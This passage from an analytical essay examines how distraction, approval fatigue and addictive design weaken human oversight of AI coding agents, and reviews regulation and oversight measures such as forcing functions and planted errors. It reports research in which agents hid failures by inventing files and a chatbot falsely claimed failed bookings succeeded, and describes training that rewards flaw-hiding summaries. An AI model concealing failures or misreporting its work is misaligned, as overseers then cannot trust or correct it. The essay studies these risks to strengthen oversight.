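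People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. This makes oversight hard to measure from a computer's activity log, since a developer who has stopped typing may be studying the code or watching a video.

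Participants found half of the silent defects (12 of 24) when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1 percent) when they had one correct task in between. If these rates held outside the laboratory and a company's agents produced 30 silent defects in a month, about 15 would escape at the first rate and about 27 at the second. A single success would then be enough to undo the warning from the earlier failure.

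But they probably don't hold. Only six people did the 11 tasks, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The lower figure, 9 percent, is also hard to explain as a warning that wore off. People found 39 percent of the silent defects before they had seen any visible failure in a round, so if the effect of the failure had merely faded, detection should have returned to about that level. Either one success made people much more careless than they were at the start, or the small number of tasks exaggerated the drop. The second explanation seems more likely, since over all tasks people did no better after a visible failure (40 percent) than before one.

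The experiment examined convenience, since participants had no feed to watch. They knew that researchers were recording their eyes, pulse and keystrokes, yet they missed most of the silent defects. This shows that oversight can fail without any entertainment. It doesn't show that using the agent had weakened their ability, because nobody tested how many similar mistakes they would have caught in a colleague's code. The share of defects missed in daily work could be higher or lower. Developers know their own projects better than a laboratory exercise, but they also have deadlines, and mistakes in a large program are harder to find.

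Pleasure does appear in the interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users before the experiment. One reported scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Others said they stopped checking once the system had done well for a while, or when they were in a hurry. People may stop checking because it is convenient, and then watch a feed instead. Researchers could test whether the feed adds to the harm by repeating the experiment with a wait of a few minutes in each task. They would give some people a video app for the wait, others a dull magazine and others nothing, and compare how many silent defects each group found. If the people with the magazine missed as many as those with the app, superstimuli would contribute little to the problem.

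### Approval fatigue

People who supervise an agent every day also face approval fatigue from its constant requests for permission. If an agent asks 60 times a day and one request in 600 would do damage, the user sees one harmful request every ten working days, after approving about 599 harmless ones. In the test Castelo and colleagues used, one picture in ten required a different response, and people still pressed at the wrong time. A harmful request that comes once every two weeks is probably much easier to miss.

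Mitchell and colleagues point out that approving an agent's commands is also harder than it looks. To judge one command properly, the user has to remember the agent's overall plan, know what it has already done and foresee the command's consequences. Users therefore look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who relied on the automatic check took the second shortcut. People keep using these shortcuts because they save a lot of time and usually work.

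### When weak approvals become training data

Approval fatigue would be more dangerous if it changed the agents as well as the users, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how it could. Developers train agents on human ratings and also judge agents in use by measures such as how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts a fluent explanation. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will favor whatever makes approval easy, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out awkward details. Overseers then have less to examine and become even less attentive, which makes their next approvals less useful as training data.

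A hypothetical example shows why training would favor the wrong behavior. An agent produces 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. It can describe them in detail, which encourages the user to read closely, or it can write a smooth summary that she skims.

| | Detailed description | Smooth summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 76 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Flawed plans approved | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
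| Total approvals | 84 | 96 |

The smooth summary gets 12 more approvals, but ten of those are for flawed plans. A developer who looks only at the total will conclude that users prefer the smooth summary and, without intending any harm, train the agent to write more like it. A video app makes the same error when it treats watch time as a measure of what people want, but here the agent learns to get its overseer's consent.

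This is also the closest link between oversight and premise 2, because optimization would then select for outputs that people approve against their better judgment. Such outputs might not be pleasant. A plan that is easy to approve may appeal to the user only because approving it lets them get back to something else.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and it is still a hypothesis. Some evidence supports its separate parts. People approve flawed work, and in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, training on user ratings taught a chatbot to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which agents concealed failures by making up files or replacing sources they couldn't reach. But no one has observed the whole cycle, in which worse approvals produce a smoother agent, which in turn leads to worse approvals.

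This feedback loop may also be easier to break than it sounds. Developers can train coding agents on whether the code passes tests, which doesn't depend on how tired the user is. They can also compare a sample of approvals with the judgment of a rested expert, and they increasingly use AI-generated feedback instead of human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues object that this leaves less human feedback to correct the system. That is a reasonable concern, but relying less on human feedback also reduces the influence of a tired user's approvals on training. Tests have weaknesses too, since an agent that learns only to pass them may learn to produce the kind of silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

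### Whether people will adapt

This problem may be temporary. People learned not to trust every search result, and they may learn when to distrust an agent. The second round of the programming experiment gives this some support. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent in the first round. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but were better at recognizing a defect when they saw one.

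However, the researchers had told them what they had missed. At work, a silent defect goes unnoticed until it causes trouble, perhaps months later and for somebody else, so the developer gets no such feedback. One participant also said that the results made him suspect a trap in the questions. That suspicion would be hard to maintain through a year of mostly correct code. If ordinary use taught people to supervise agents, those who often delegated work to them should have done better than the rest. They did not, although a modest advantage could easily go undetected in a sample of 36.

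Mitchell and colleagues add that agents differ from search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge and an agent acts. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. But a better agent makes fewer mistakes as well as less familiar ones, so the outcome depends on whether its errors become rarer faster than people become worse at catching them. If an agent goes from ten silent defects per thousand tasks to two, and the user goes from catching half of them to catching none, the number that escape still falls from five to two. The product is then safer even though the user supervises it less well, unless the two remaining defects are much more serious than the earlier ones or the agent has learned to hide them.

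Better tools could help too. An agent could list the requirements its tests covered, or a second system could look for cases they missed. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are part of the answer but point out that a tired person won't read a good explanation any more carefully than a bad one. Explanations can also be wrong, and a convincing one may make people trust a mistake. In the experiment, the most useful evidence came from tests that people aimed at a particular requirement. A tool that suggested such tests would probably help more than a longer account of the agent's reasoning, though people produced evidence of a defect five times without recognizing it.

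### Why checking less can be sensible

People who don't check an agent's work may be right not to. Reviewing everything it does would use up much of the time it saves, and Dissanayake and colleagues accept that users shouldn't have to be constantly vigilant. One participant in the experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and he would have checked important work more carefully.

A rough calculation shows when this is reasonable. People who fixed a silent defect spent about five minutes longer than people who missed one. Suppose those five minutes raise the chance of catching a defect by 50 percentage points. If one task in three has a silent defect, as in the experiment, the extra check catches one defect every six tasks, or one for every 30 minutes of checking. The check is worthwhile if an undetected defect would take more than 30 minutes to put right. If only one task in a hundred has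 a defect, catching each one takes nearly 17 hours of checking. The developer should probably skip the check for a personal website, but do it every time for software that controls a hospital's drug supply.

A fall in checking is not by itself evidence that anyone's ability to supervise AI has declined. Someone who used to review every line of code and now reviews only the code that handles payments may have become a better overseer, because she focuses on where mistakes matter most.

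But selective checking works only if people choose the right things to check. Confidence was a poor guide, since participants were confident about most of the defects they missed. Their sense of how thorough they had been was more useful. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. Knowing in advance which tasks could do serious harm would be an even better guide, because it doesn't depend on noticing that something is wrong.

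The calculation also leaves out the practice the developer gets from checking. When she skips one check, she saves five minutes and usually loses nothing. If she skips a hundred, she may lose some of the skill that made her checks useful, and five minutes of checking would then raise the chance of catching a defect by less than 50 points. Each decision to skip can be correct by itself and still contribute to the loss, just as each volunteer in the engineer's town could reasonably decide to stay home.

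## Limits on addictive design and whether they work

Making the stories less absorbing could bring the engineer back to his checking. Premise 5 holds that institutions and safeguards don't make up for lost oversight capacity. That premise would be weaker if governments or companies could cheaply reduce people's exposure to such products. They can change what a system optimizes, how its interface works, how long people may use it or how old users must be.

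### Changing what the system optimizes

A feed could rank items by considered preference as well as engagement. The platform would ask a sample of users the next day whether they were glad to have seen certain items, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction, multiplied by a weight, to every item's score. In the earlier ranking example, a stranger's rant about parking scored 1.6 and a friend's holiday clip 1.2. If the model predicts a 70 percent chance that the user will be glad to have seen the clip and a 30 percent chance for the rant, any weight above 1 puts the clip first.

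The platform would have to ask about whole sessions as well as single clips, and include people who had left. If 300 of 1,000 users regret their time on an app and half of those delete it before the survey arrives, the company will find regret among 150 of the remaining 850, or 18 percent instead of 30. A version of the feed that drove away more unhappy users would therefore appear to cause less regret.

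Surveys can't deal with a feed that changes what people want, because a man whose tastes have shifted may sincerely say he is glad. A penalty for induced preference change is meant for this case. The man in the earlier example finishes 60 of 100 woodworking clips. Once he has been drawn into a feud, he finishes 77 of 100 clips about it, but with his original tastes he would have finished only 50. If the system's score is the number of clips he finishes plus λ times the number he would have finished with his original tastes, the feud scores 77 + 50λ and woodworking scores 60 + 60λ. Woodworking scores higher when λ is above 1.7.

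The difficulty is measuring tastes he no longer has. A company could estimate them from similar people whose feeds it has left in random or chronological order, but it would also have to choose a starting date. If it records his "original" tastes today, after five years on the app, the penalty preserves any changes the app has already made to them. A very high λ also has a drawback, because it stops the feed from introducing him to cello music he would have come to love.

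Regulators have started asking platforms to change the objective of their recommender systems without saying what the new one should be. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". EU guidance on minors, summarized in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, asks platforms to prioritize what children explicitly say they want over signals from their behavior. The guidance is more precise, but it doesn't cover adults. Under the Commission's looser wording, a company could give less weight to watch time and more to comments, then say that it had complied.

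### Assistants that ask questions or call a halt

For chatbots, Chalkidis and Søgaard propose critical AI feedback, in which the assistant sometimes makes the user think instead of answering at once. They tried it in three toy examples on the open Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. In one, the model normally answered a recipe request at length, but after they added a short instruction to protect the user's thinking skills, it asked questions that might prompt the user to check the fridge. They suggest that developers could also reward this behavior in training. The examples can't show that the method preserves anyone's skills, and they say that researchers still have to test its effects.

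A proper test would quiz users afterward without AI, as the experiment with the Python library did. Counting the assistant's questions would be much easier, but a model could game the count by asking which font the user prefers and get credit for stimulating reflection. Questions could even be used to keep people chatting instead, because they get users to write back, which is what Chai's training rewarded. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that assistants already tend to end long answers by offering to say more, and think this is meant to prolong the conversation.

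Chalkidis and Søgaard's other proposal is disengagement. In its soft form, the assistant suggests a break when it detects signs of overreliance or after a set time. In its hard form, it stops responding once the user reaches a quota. They expect people with a serious problem to ignore suggestions, much like the warnings on cigarettes and betting sites. The hard form would need little new technology, since free chatbot plans already cut people off at a usage limit, which companies set to save money.

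A time limit would cut off a programmer working to a deadline but miss someone who opens a companion app forty times a day for two minutes at a time. To do better, the company would need to find out whether the use is harming the person, which requires information about sleep, work and friends that many people would rather not give a chatbot company. Users could also get around a limit by switching to another app, and a company could set it so high that hardly anyone reached it.

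### Reminders, defaults and friction

Interface changes are easier to evaluate, because researchers have measured several of them. Messages alone do very little. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported on an online gambling site that showed slot-machine players a message after 1,000 games in a row. With a plain message, 0.67 percent ended the session there. When the message included information about how people misjudge their chances, 1.39 percent did. Reminders can also backfire, as when the short-video platform's bedtime campaign increased late-night use.

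Default limits do little if people can easily dismiss them. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to keep watching. The following year NPR reported, citing internal documents from a lawsuit, that the tool had reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4 percent. The limits that adults set for themselves in the "Digital Addiction" experiment reduced use by 16 percent. Unlike those adults, the teenagers had not asked for a limit, and all of them could override it within seconds.

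Friction, meaning a small obstacle before a tempting activity, has worked better among people who want the obstacle. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait and take a breath before a chosen app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. Users backed out 36 percent of the time. By the sixth week, they were trying to open the chosen apps 37 percent less often than in the first week. In a follow-up experiment, the chance to back out had the largest effect, and a message encouraging reflection added little. The 280 users had installed the app themselves and the field study had no comparison group, so some might have cut back anyway.

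Removing a feature that keeps people watching may also work. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had some of 76 American Netflix users turn off autoplay, and those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. A viewer who does nothing stops watching when autoplay is off, but usually continues after a reminder.

For someone supervising an AI agent, the timing of a few seconds' delay before a feed opens may matter more than the total time the delay saves. A developer who opens a feed out of habit when the agent starts work gets a chance to notice what she is doing. No one has tested whether she would then go back to reading the agent's plan or find another way to pass the time.

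### Limits on hours and age

China has tried compulsory limits on a larger scale than any other country. From November 2019 it barred people under 18 from online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and limited them to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), David Zendle and colleagues examined records of more than 7 billion hours of play. After the rules took effect, an account was 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance that only a doubling would count as a meaningful change, so they didn't interpret this as a real increase. They also found no reduction after China tightened the rules in 2021.

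The records didn't show which players were minors, so a rise in heavy play among adults could have hidden a fall among children. Suppose minors held one account in five and were as likely as adults to play heavily, and the rules halved the number who did. Out of every 100 heavy players before the rules, 20 would have been minors, and 10 of those would have remained afterward. For the total to reach 114, the number of adults playing heavily would have had to rise 30 percent, from 80 to 104. That is possible but unlikely over a short period. A simpler explanation is that many children borrowed an adult's account or that games enforced the rules poorly. The study covered only part of the industry, and larger companies may have enforced the rules better.

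Age limits have the widest political support, but they would do nothing for the adults who oversee AI today, such as a developer who approves an agent's commands. The EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and make platforms safe for older minors, as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*. If AI products reduce children's interest in politics, as entertainment television seems to have done in Italy, such rules could help the voters and regulators of the 2040s.

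### What the law requires

The main legal measures differ in whom they protect and in how far they have got:

| Measure | Main requirement | Does it cover adults? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cases against TikTok and Meta | Assess and reduce the risks of addictive design | Yes | Preliminary findings |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use | Yes, though several bans protect only minors | Proposal |
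| California SB 243 | Suicide-prevention protocol; break reminders | The break reminders are only for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | Suicide-prevention protocol; reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Yes | In force since November 2025 |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Risk assessments, time quotas and reminders | Scope unclear | Issued in 2026 |

The European cases rest on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalized feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often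 people open it. The Commission also found TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the drop of a minute and a half. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

The same press release asserts that constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". The evidence on self-control supports a more modest claim, that many people use these apps more than they would choose to. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6 percent of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion that it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

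In July the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made much the same case against Meta. On November 6 the Commission issued a second finding against TikTok, over "rabbit holes". *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) explains that this finding concerns repeated exposure to content that can damage the mental health of young people and vulnerable adults. That harm is different from lost time, and a feed could avoid it while remaining just as hard to stop using. None of the three findings is final, so none has yet forced a change.

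The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on November 11, 2026, would reach far more companies. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which covers children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, services would have to let people turn off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. These include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (rewards for returning every day) and certain interactions with AI. The act would ban paid loot boxes, which are random rewards in games, only for minors.

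Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves the work to users. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the law. The Commission considered but rejected turning addictive features off by default, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. The measured effects suggest that she is right about the default. An off switch will help people like the 280 who installed the app one sec, and probably few others.

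Another part of the proposal could matter more for chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A company could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into staying, even if it sold them nothing. The proposal also bans repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which might cover a companion that keeps pleading after a goodbye. That ban might not cover a single promise of "one more thing", the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiment, although the general ban on manipulative interfaces still could.

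The proposal is some way from taking effect. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not taken positions on it at the time of publication, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The proposal also covers only what businesses do to consumers, so it would apply to the feed on a developer's own phone but probably not to the coding agent her employer buys.

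The American state laws are already in force but require less. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Lawmakers removed a clause that would have stopped companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. New York requires reminders for adults too, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, but they only have to state that the user isn't talking to a human. A three-hour reminder would rarely have reached the participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial, who mostly chatted for a few minutes a day. The federal Addictive Design Act, from July 2026, is still a bill.

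China's measures on human-like AI come closest to the hard limits that Chalkidis and Søgaard favor. According to them, the measures include mental-health risk assessments, time quotas and reminders of reality. A draft from December 2025 would also have required companion services to stop when the user asked to leave, which directly addresses apps that pressure users to stay. By contrast, Chalkidis and Søgaard think the EU AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques doesn't cover addiction, because companies don't intend to cause it. That is debatable, since the ban refers to a technique's effect as well as its objective, but no regulator has yet applied the ban to a companion app.

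American courts have moved faster than Congress. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The sum is tiny for these companies, but many similar cases are pending. If 2,000 of them ended with the same award, the total would be $12 billion, enough to make a company reconsider autoplay. The plaintiffs are mostly young people, their families and schools, so a company could respond by changing the product only for minors.

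### Speech, choice and company

American companies can argue that arranging posts is a form of speech, so a law on ranking restricts speech. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expressive. But the majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", which fairly describes pure engagement ranking. Rules on autoplay or notifications are easier to defend than rules on ranking, because every post remains available. A law requiring platforms to demote hostile political posts, as was done in one experiment on X, would be much harder to defend.

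The autonomy objection is that adults may enjoy an absorbing feed and shouldn't need permission to use it. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) reply in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief with the same name as the proposal, that manipulative and addictive designs can themselves undermine autonomy. This reply is convincing when a design works against what a person has just said, such as a goodbye, but less so when the person has never wanted to stop. The objection is stronger against a quota, which overrules an adult who wants to continue, than against a default, which the adult can change with one tap. It is therefore a weak argument against the proposal by EDRi, a digital rights network, in its position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that features encouraging people to spend time or money should be off unless the user turns them on.

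There is some public support for the defaults, though less than their advocates suggest. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, cites a consultation in which 58 percent preferred to opt in to such features, but that figure counts only people who already wanted the EU to act on addictive design.

Companies also complain that nobody can say where good design ends and addictive design begins. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how platforms can comply with the Digital Services Act while pursuing the legitimate aim of attracting users. *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act* summarizes TikTok's position that the science of digital addiction is still developing and that screen time is a poor measure of harm. TikTok is largely right on both points. When Meta added survey answers to its ranking, satisfaction and engagement both rose. A law that treated every rise in use as a sign of addiction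 would have penalized that change even though users were more satisfied.

Lawmakers can target specific features, as the Digital Fairness Act does with autoplay and streaks, but companies will invent new ones. The Commission could update the rules. It could also require a test that doesn't depend on a definition of addiction. A platform would offer a random group of adults an easy way to turn a feature off, remind them of it once, and report how many still had it off a month later. If most did, the feature should probably be off by default. A company could bias the test by making the rest of the app worse without the feature, so an outside researcher would need to run it.

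Limits on companion chatbots raise a harder problem, because the people who use them most may have the least other company. A two-hour quota would cut the widower's three-hour evening conversations with his chatbot by a third, and it wouldn't bring his friends back. The trial with warmer and colder chatbots is a poor guide to what he would lose, because probably few of its participants depended on their chatbot as he does. Suddenly withdrawing a chatbot can also distress its users, as happened with GPT-4o.

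Lawmakers could avoid most of this harm by regulating how a companion behaves instead of how long people can use it. The widower could then talk for as long as he liked to a chatbot that didn't try to keep him talking when he said goodnight. The wellness app Flourish already behaves this way.

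## Protecting the people and institutions that supervise AI

A developer can open a video app while her AI agent works, no matter how politely companion chatbots behave. If employers, software makers or the law can keep her oversight effective despite such distractions, premise 5 is false and the argument fails at its last step.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended (European Commission, *Article 14*), requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a human overseer can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them safely. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

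These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The briefing attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show that they comply. By October the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

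The article is strong on two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. A stop button gives the overseer causal power, and knowing how to read the output gives her epistemic access. The article is much weaker on self-control, requiring only awareness of a bias, and it doesn't mention the overseer's motives. Awareness gives limited protection. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automatic check didn't guarantee correct code, and they still missed most of the silent defects.

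Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the system's developer, which controls only some of the causes. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the organization that uses the system decides how many cases a person reviews in an hour. A different article requires that organization to choose competent overseers and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that developers will think printing a notice is enough, and they argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias.

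A regulator would also struggle to prove a violation. One bad approval could be an honest mistake, so showing a bias would take many decisions for which someone knows the right answers. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a developer promises that its system will invite women to interviews at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An overseer who lets this pass may be deferring to the machine, or she may have decided that a difference of one invitation is too little evidence of unfairness. Expert witnesses could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as how quickly she approved each case.

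The law also won't cover most of the overseers discussed so far. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and an ordinary coding agent probably isn't one of them.

### Committing to an answer first

Mitchell and colleagues go well beyond awareness, listing more than twenty measures that cover the design of approval screens, what needs approval, monitoring, training, working hours and the division of roles.

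The best-tested of these designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a reviewer might have to write down her own judgment before she sees the AI's. If she has already noted that a payment looks wrong, the AI's reassurance has to overcome her objection, whereas she may never form her own view if she reads the reassurance first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 American adults. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions, and for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the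 suggestion. Others had no AI. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing bad advice. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

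Forcing also made no real difference to accuracy across all the meals. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that when its advice was good, people were right about 72 percent of the time under the ordinary design and about 67 percent with forcing. That gap may be chance. If it is real, the downside of forcing grows as AI improves. Out of 1,000 suggestions with only ten wrong, forcing would lead people to correct about two more errors but make about 50 more mistakes when the AI was right. That could still be worthwhile for commands that delete a database, but probably not for choosing a side dish.

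Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

In an experiment closer to supervising an agent, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked some of them what the plan assumed and others what would happen if a key step changed. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people asked about changes, but neither group differed reliably from people given no question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated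 with lower accuracy than no question. The experiment therefore gives little support for adding either question to a coding agent.

### Competition and friction

Users in that experiment rated the question about changes as more helpful, but those who got it accepted the most faulty work. A company that chose between the two prompts based on user ratings would have picked the wrong one.

In the experiment with meals, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones but were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), and the difference could be due to chance. Dislike of the forcing designs was clear among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also benefited most from them. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

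Even a mild dislike matters when products compete. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Suppose two coding agents are equally good, but one makes users state their own judgment before every approval. If this drives an extra 2 percent of its remaining users to the other agent each month, the company loses about a fifth of them in a year. Its A/B tests would show that the prompt was driving users away long before anyone had counted the mistakes it prevented. Yudkowsky's argument about addictive games also applies here, because a company that holds back loses customers to one that doesn't.

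Employers have a reason to resist this, because they pay for the mistakes and can buy the stricter product. A law requiring the same friction of everyone would also remove the disadvantage. Buçinca and colleagues suggest a third option: using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait before each of 60 requests takes half an hour a day, but a wait before only the five riskiest takes two and a half minutes. The software would then have to identify the risky requests, and it may miss a silent defect.

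People should be more willing to adopt batch review, because it interrupts them less. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the user can see how they relate. A developer might review six batches a day instead of 60 separate requests. She can't undo a payment or a sent email, so Mitchell and colleagues would also make the agent stop before consequential actions.

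A batch can still be too large to read. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical errors or making sure that borderline students got a fair grade. Checking a batch also has to be easier than redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

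### When the overseer can't judge well

A tired reviewer can commit to a careless guess before seeing the AI's answer as easily as she can carelessly approve that answer afterward. Training people to notice their own fatigue has a similar weakness, because it relies on the judgment that fatigue impairs. Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, breaks, rotation, separate roles and later audits still work when reviewers are tired, because they don't depend on how clearly the reviewer is thinking.

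An employer can plant known errors in an AI agent's output and record whether the reviewer catches them. If she misses several, she gets a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The method could also keep people alert by making errors less rare. A developer who gets 60 requests a day, with one in 600 harmful, sees a real problem once every ten working days on average. Planting one error a day would give her ten more to find in that time.

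Planting errors is a slow way to test any one person, though. Someone who catches half of all errors could easily catch from six to 14 out of 20 by luck, so a month of daily tests would reveal a collapse in attention but not a moderate decline. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like. The employer has to make sure missed errors never reach customers.

Breaks and rotating shifts limit how long one person has to stay attentive during a long task, much as aviation rules limit pilots' hours. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on older research into vigilance and automation, so nobody yet knows how long a person can usefully supervise an AI agent. Ten minutes of scrolling could also be less restful than ten minutes of walking if part of the supervisor's attention stays on a video after the break.

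Practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill needed to check its work. If an agent doubles a programmer's output, working one day in ten without it reduces that output by only 5 percent. But unassisted work may not be enough. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations fell. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after researchers showed them what they had missed, which suggests that practice should include feedback.

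A developer with a deadline has a motive to approve her AI agent's work, so a second reviewer should approve the riskiest changes. The employer shouldn't reward that reviewer for speed. The reviewer will know less about the project, so each check will take longer.

Article 14 contains a version of this rule. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

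It is important that reviewers work separately. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 40 percent of errors. If they work independently, at least one of them will catch 64 percent. Now suppose both read the same AI-written summary, which hides half of the errors from both of them, and each independently catches 80 percent of the rest. Each still catches 40 percent of all errors alone, but together they catch only 48 percent.

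Most of these measures require an employer. A freelance programmer working at home has nobody to plant errors, send her on a break or take over the approvals. Her only protection is the friction built into her software, which competition tends to remove. Premise 5 is much more plausible for people like her than for a reviewer at a large company.

### Surveillance and targets

Employers can also look for signs of fading attention in ordinary work records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less as the day goes on, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to evaluate staff. A reviewer who expects that will hide her tiredness instead of asking for a break. Keeping individual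 records from her manager would help, but someone else would then have to arrange her breaks.

The measures can also become targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the employer wants longer reviews, a reviewer can leave the page open while she watches a video. If it wants more disagreement, she can reject work at random. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's changes are faulty and every reviewer has to reject at least 5 percent. Even a reviewer who caught every fault would have to reject four good changes for each faulty one. Laux and Ruschemeier warn of the same kind of overcorrection, in which people learn to distrust good output, and this harms the organization or the person whose case it is.

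How often a reviewer catches planted errors is harder to fake than how long a page stays open, because the employer knows the right answer. It therefore seems a better basis for decisions about breaks and training.

### Professional assessors inside the companies

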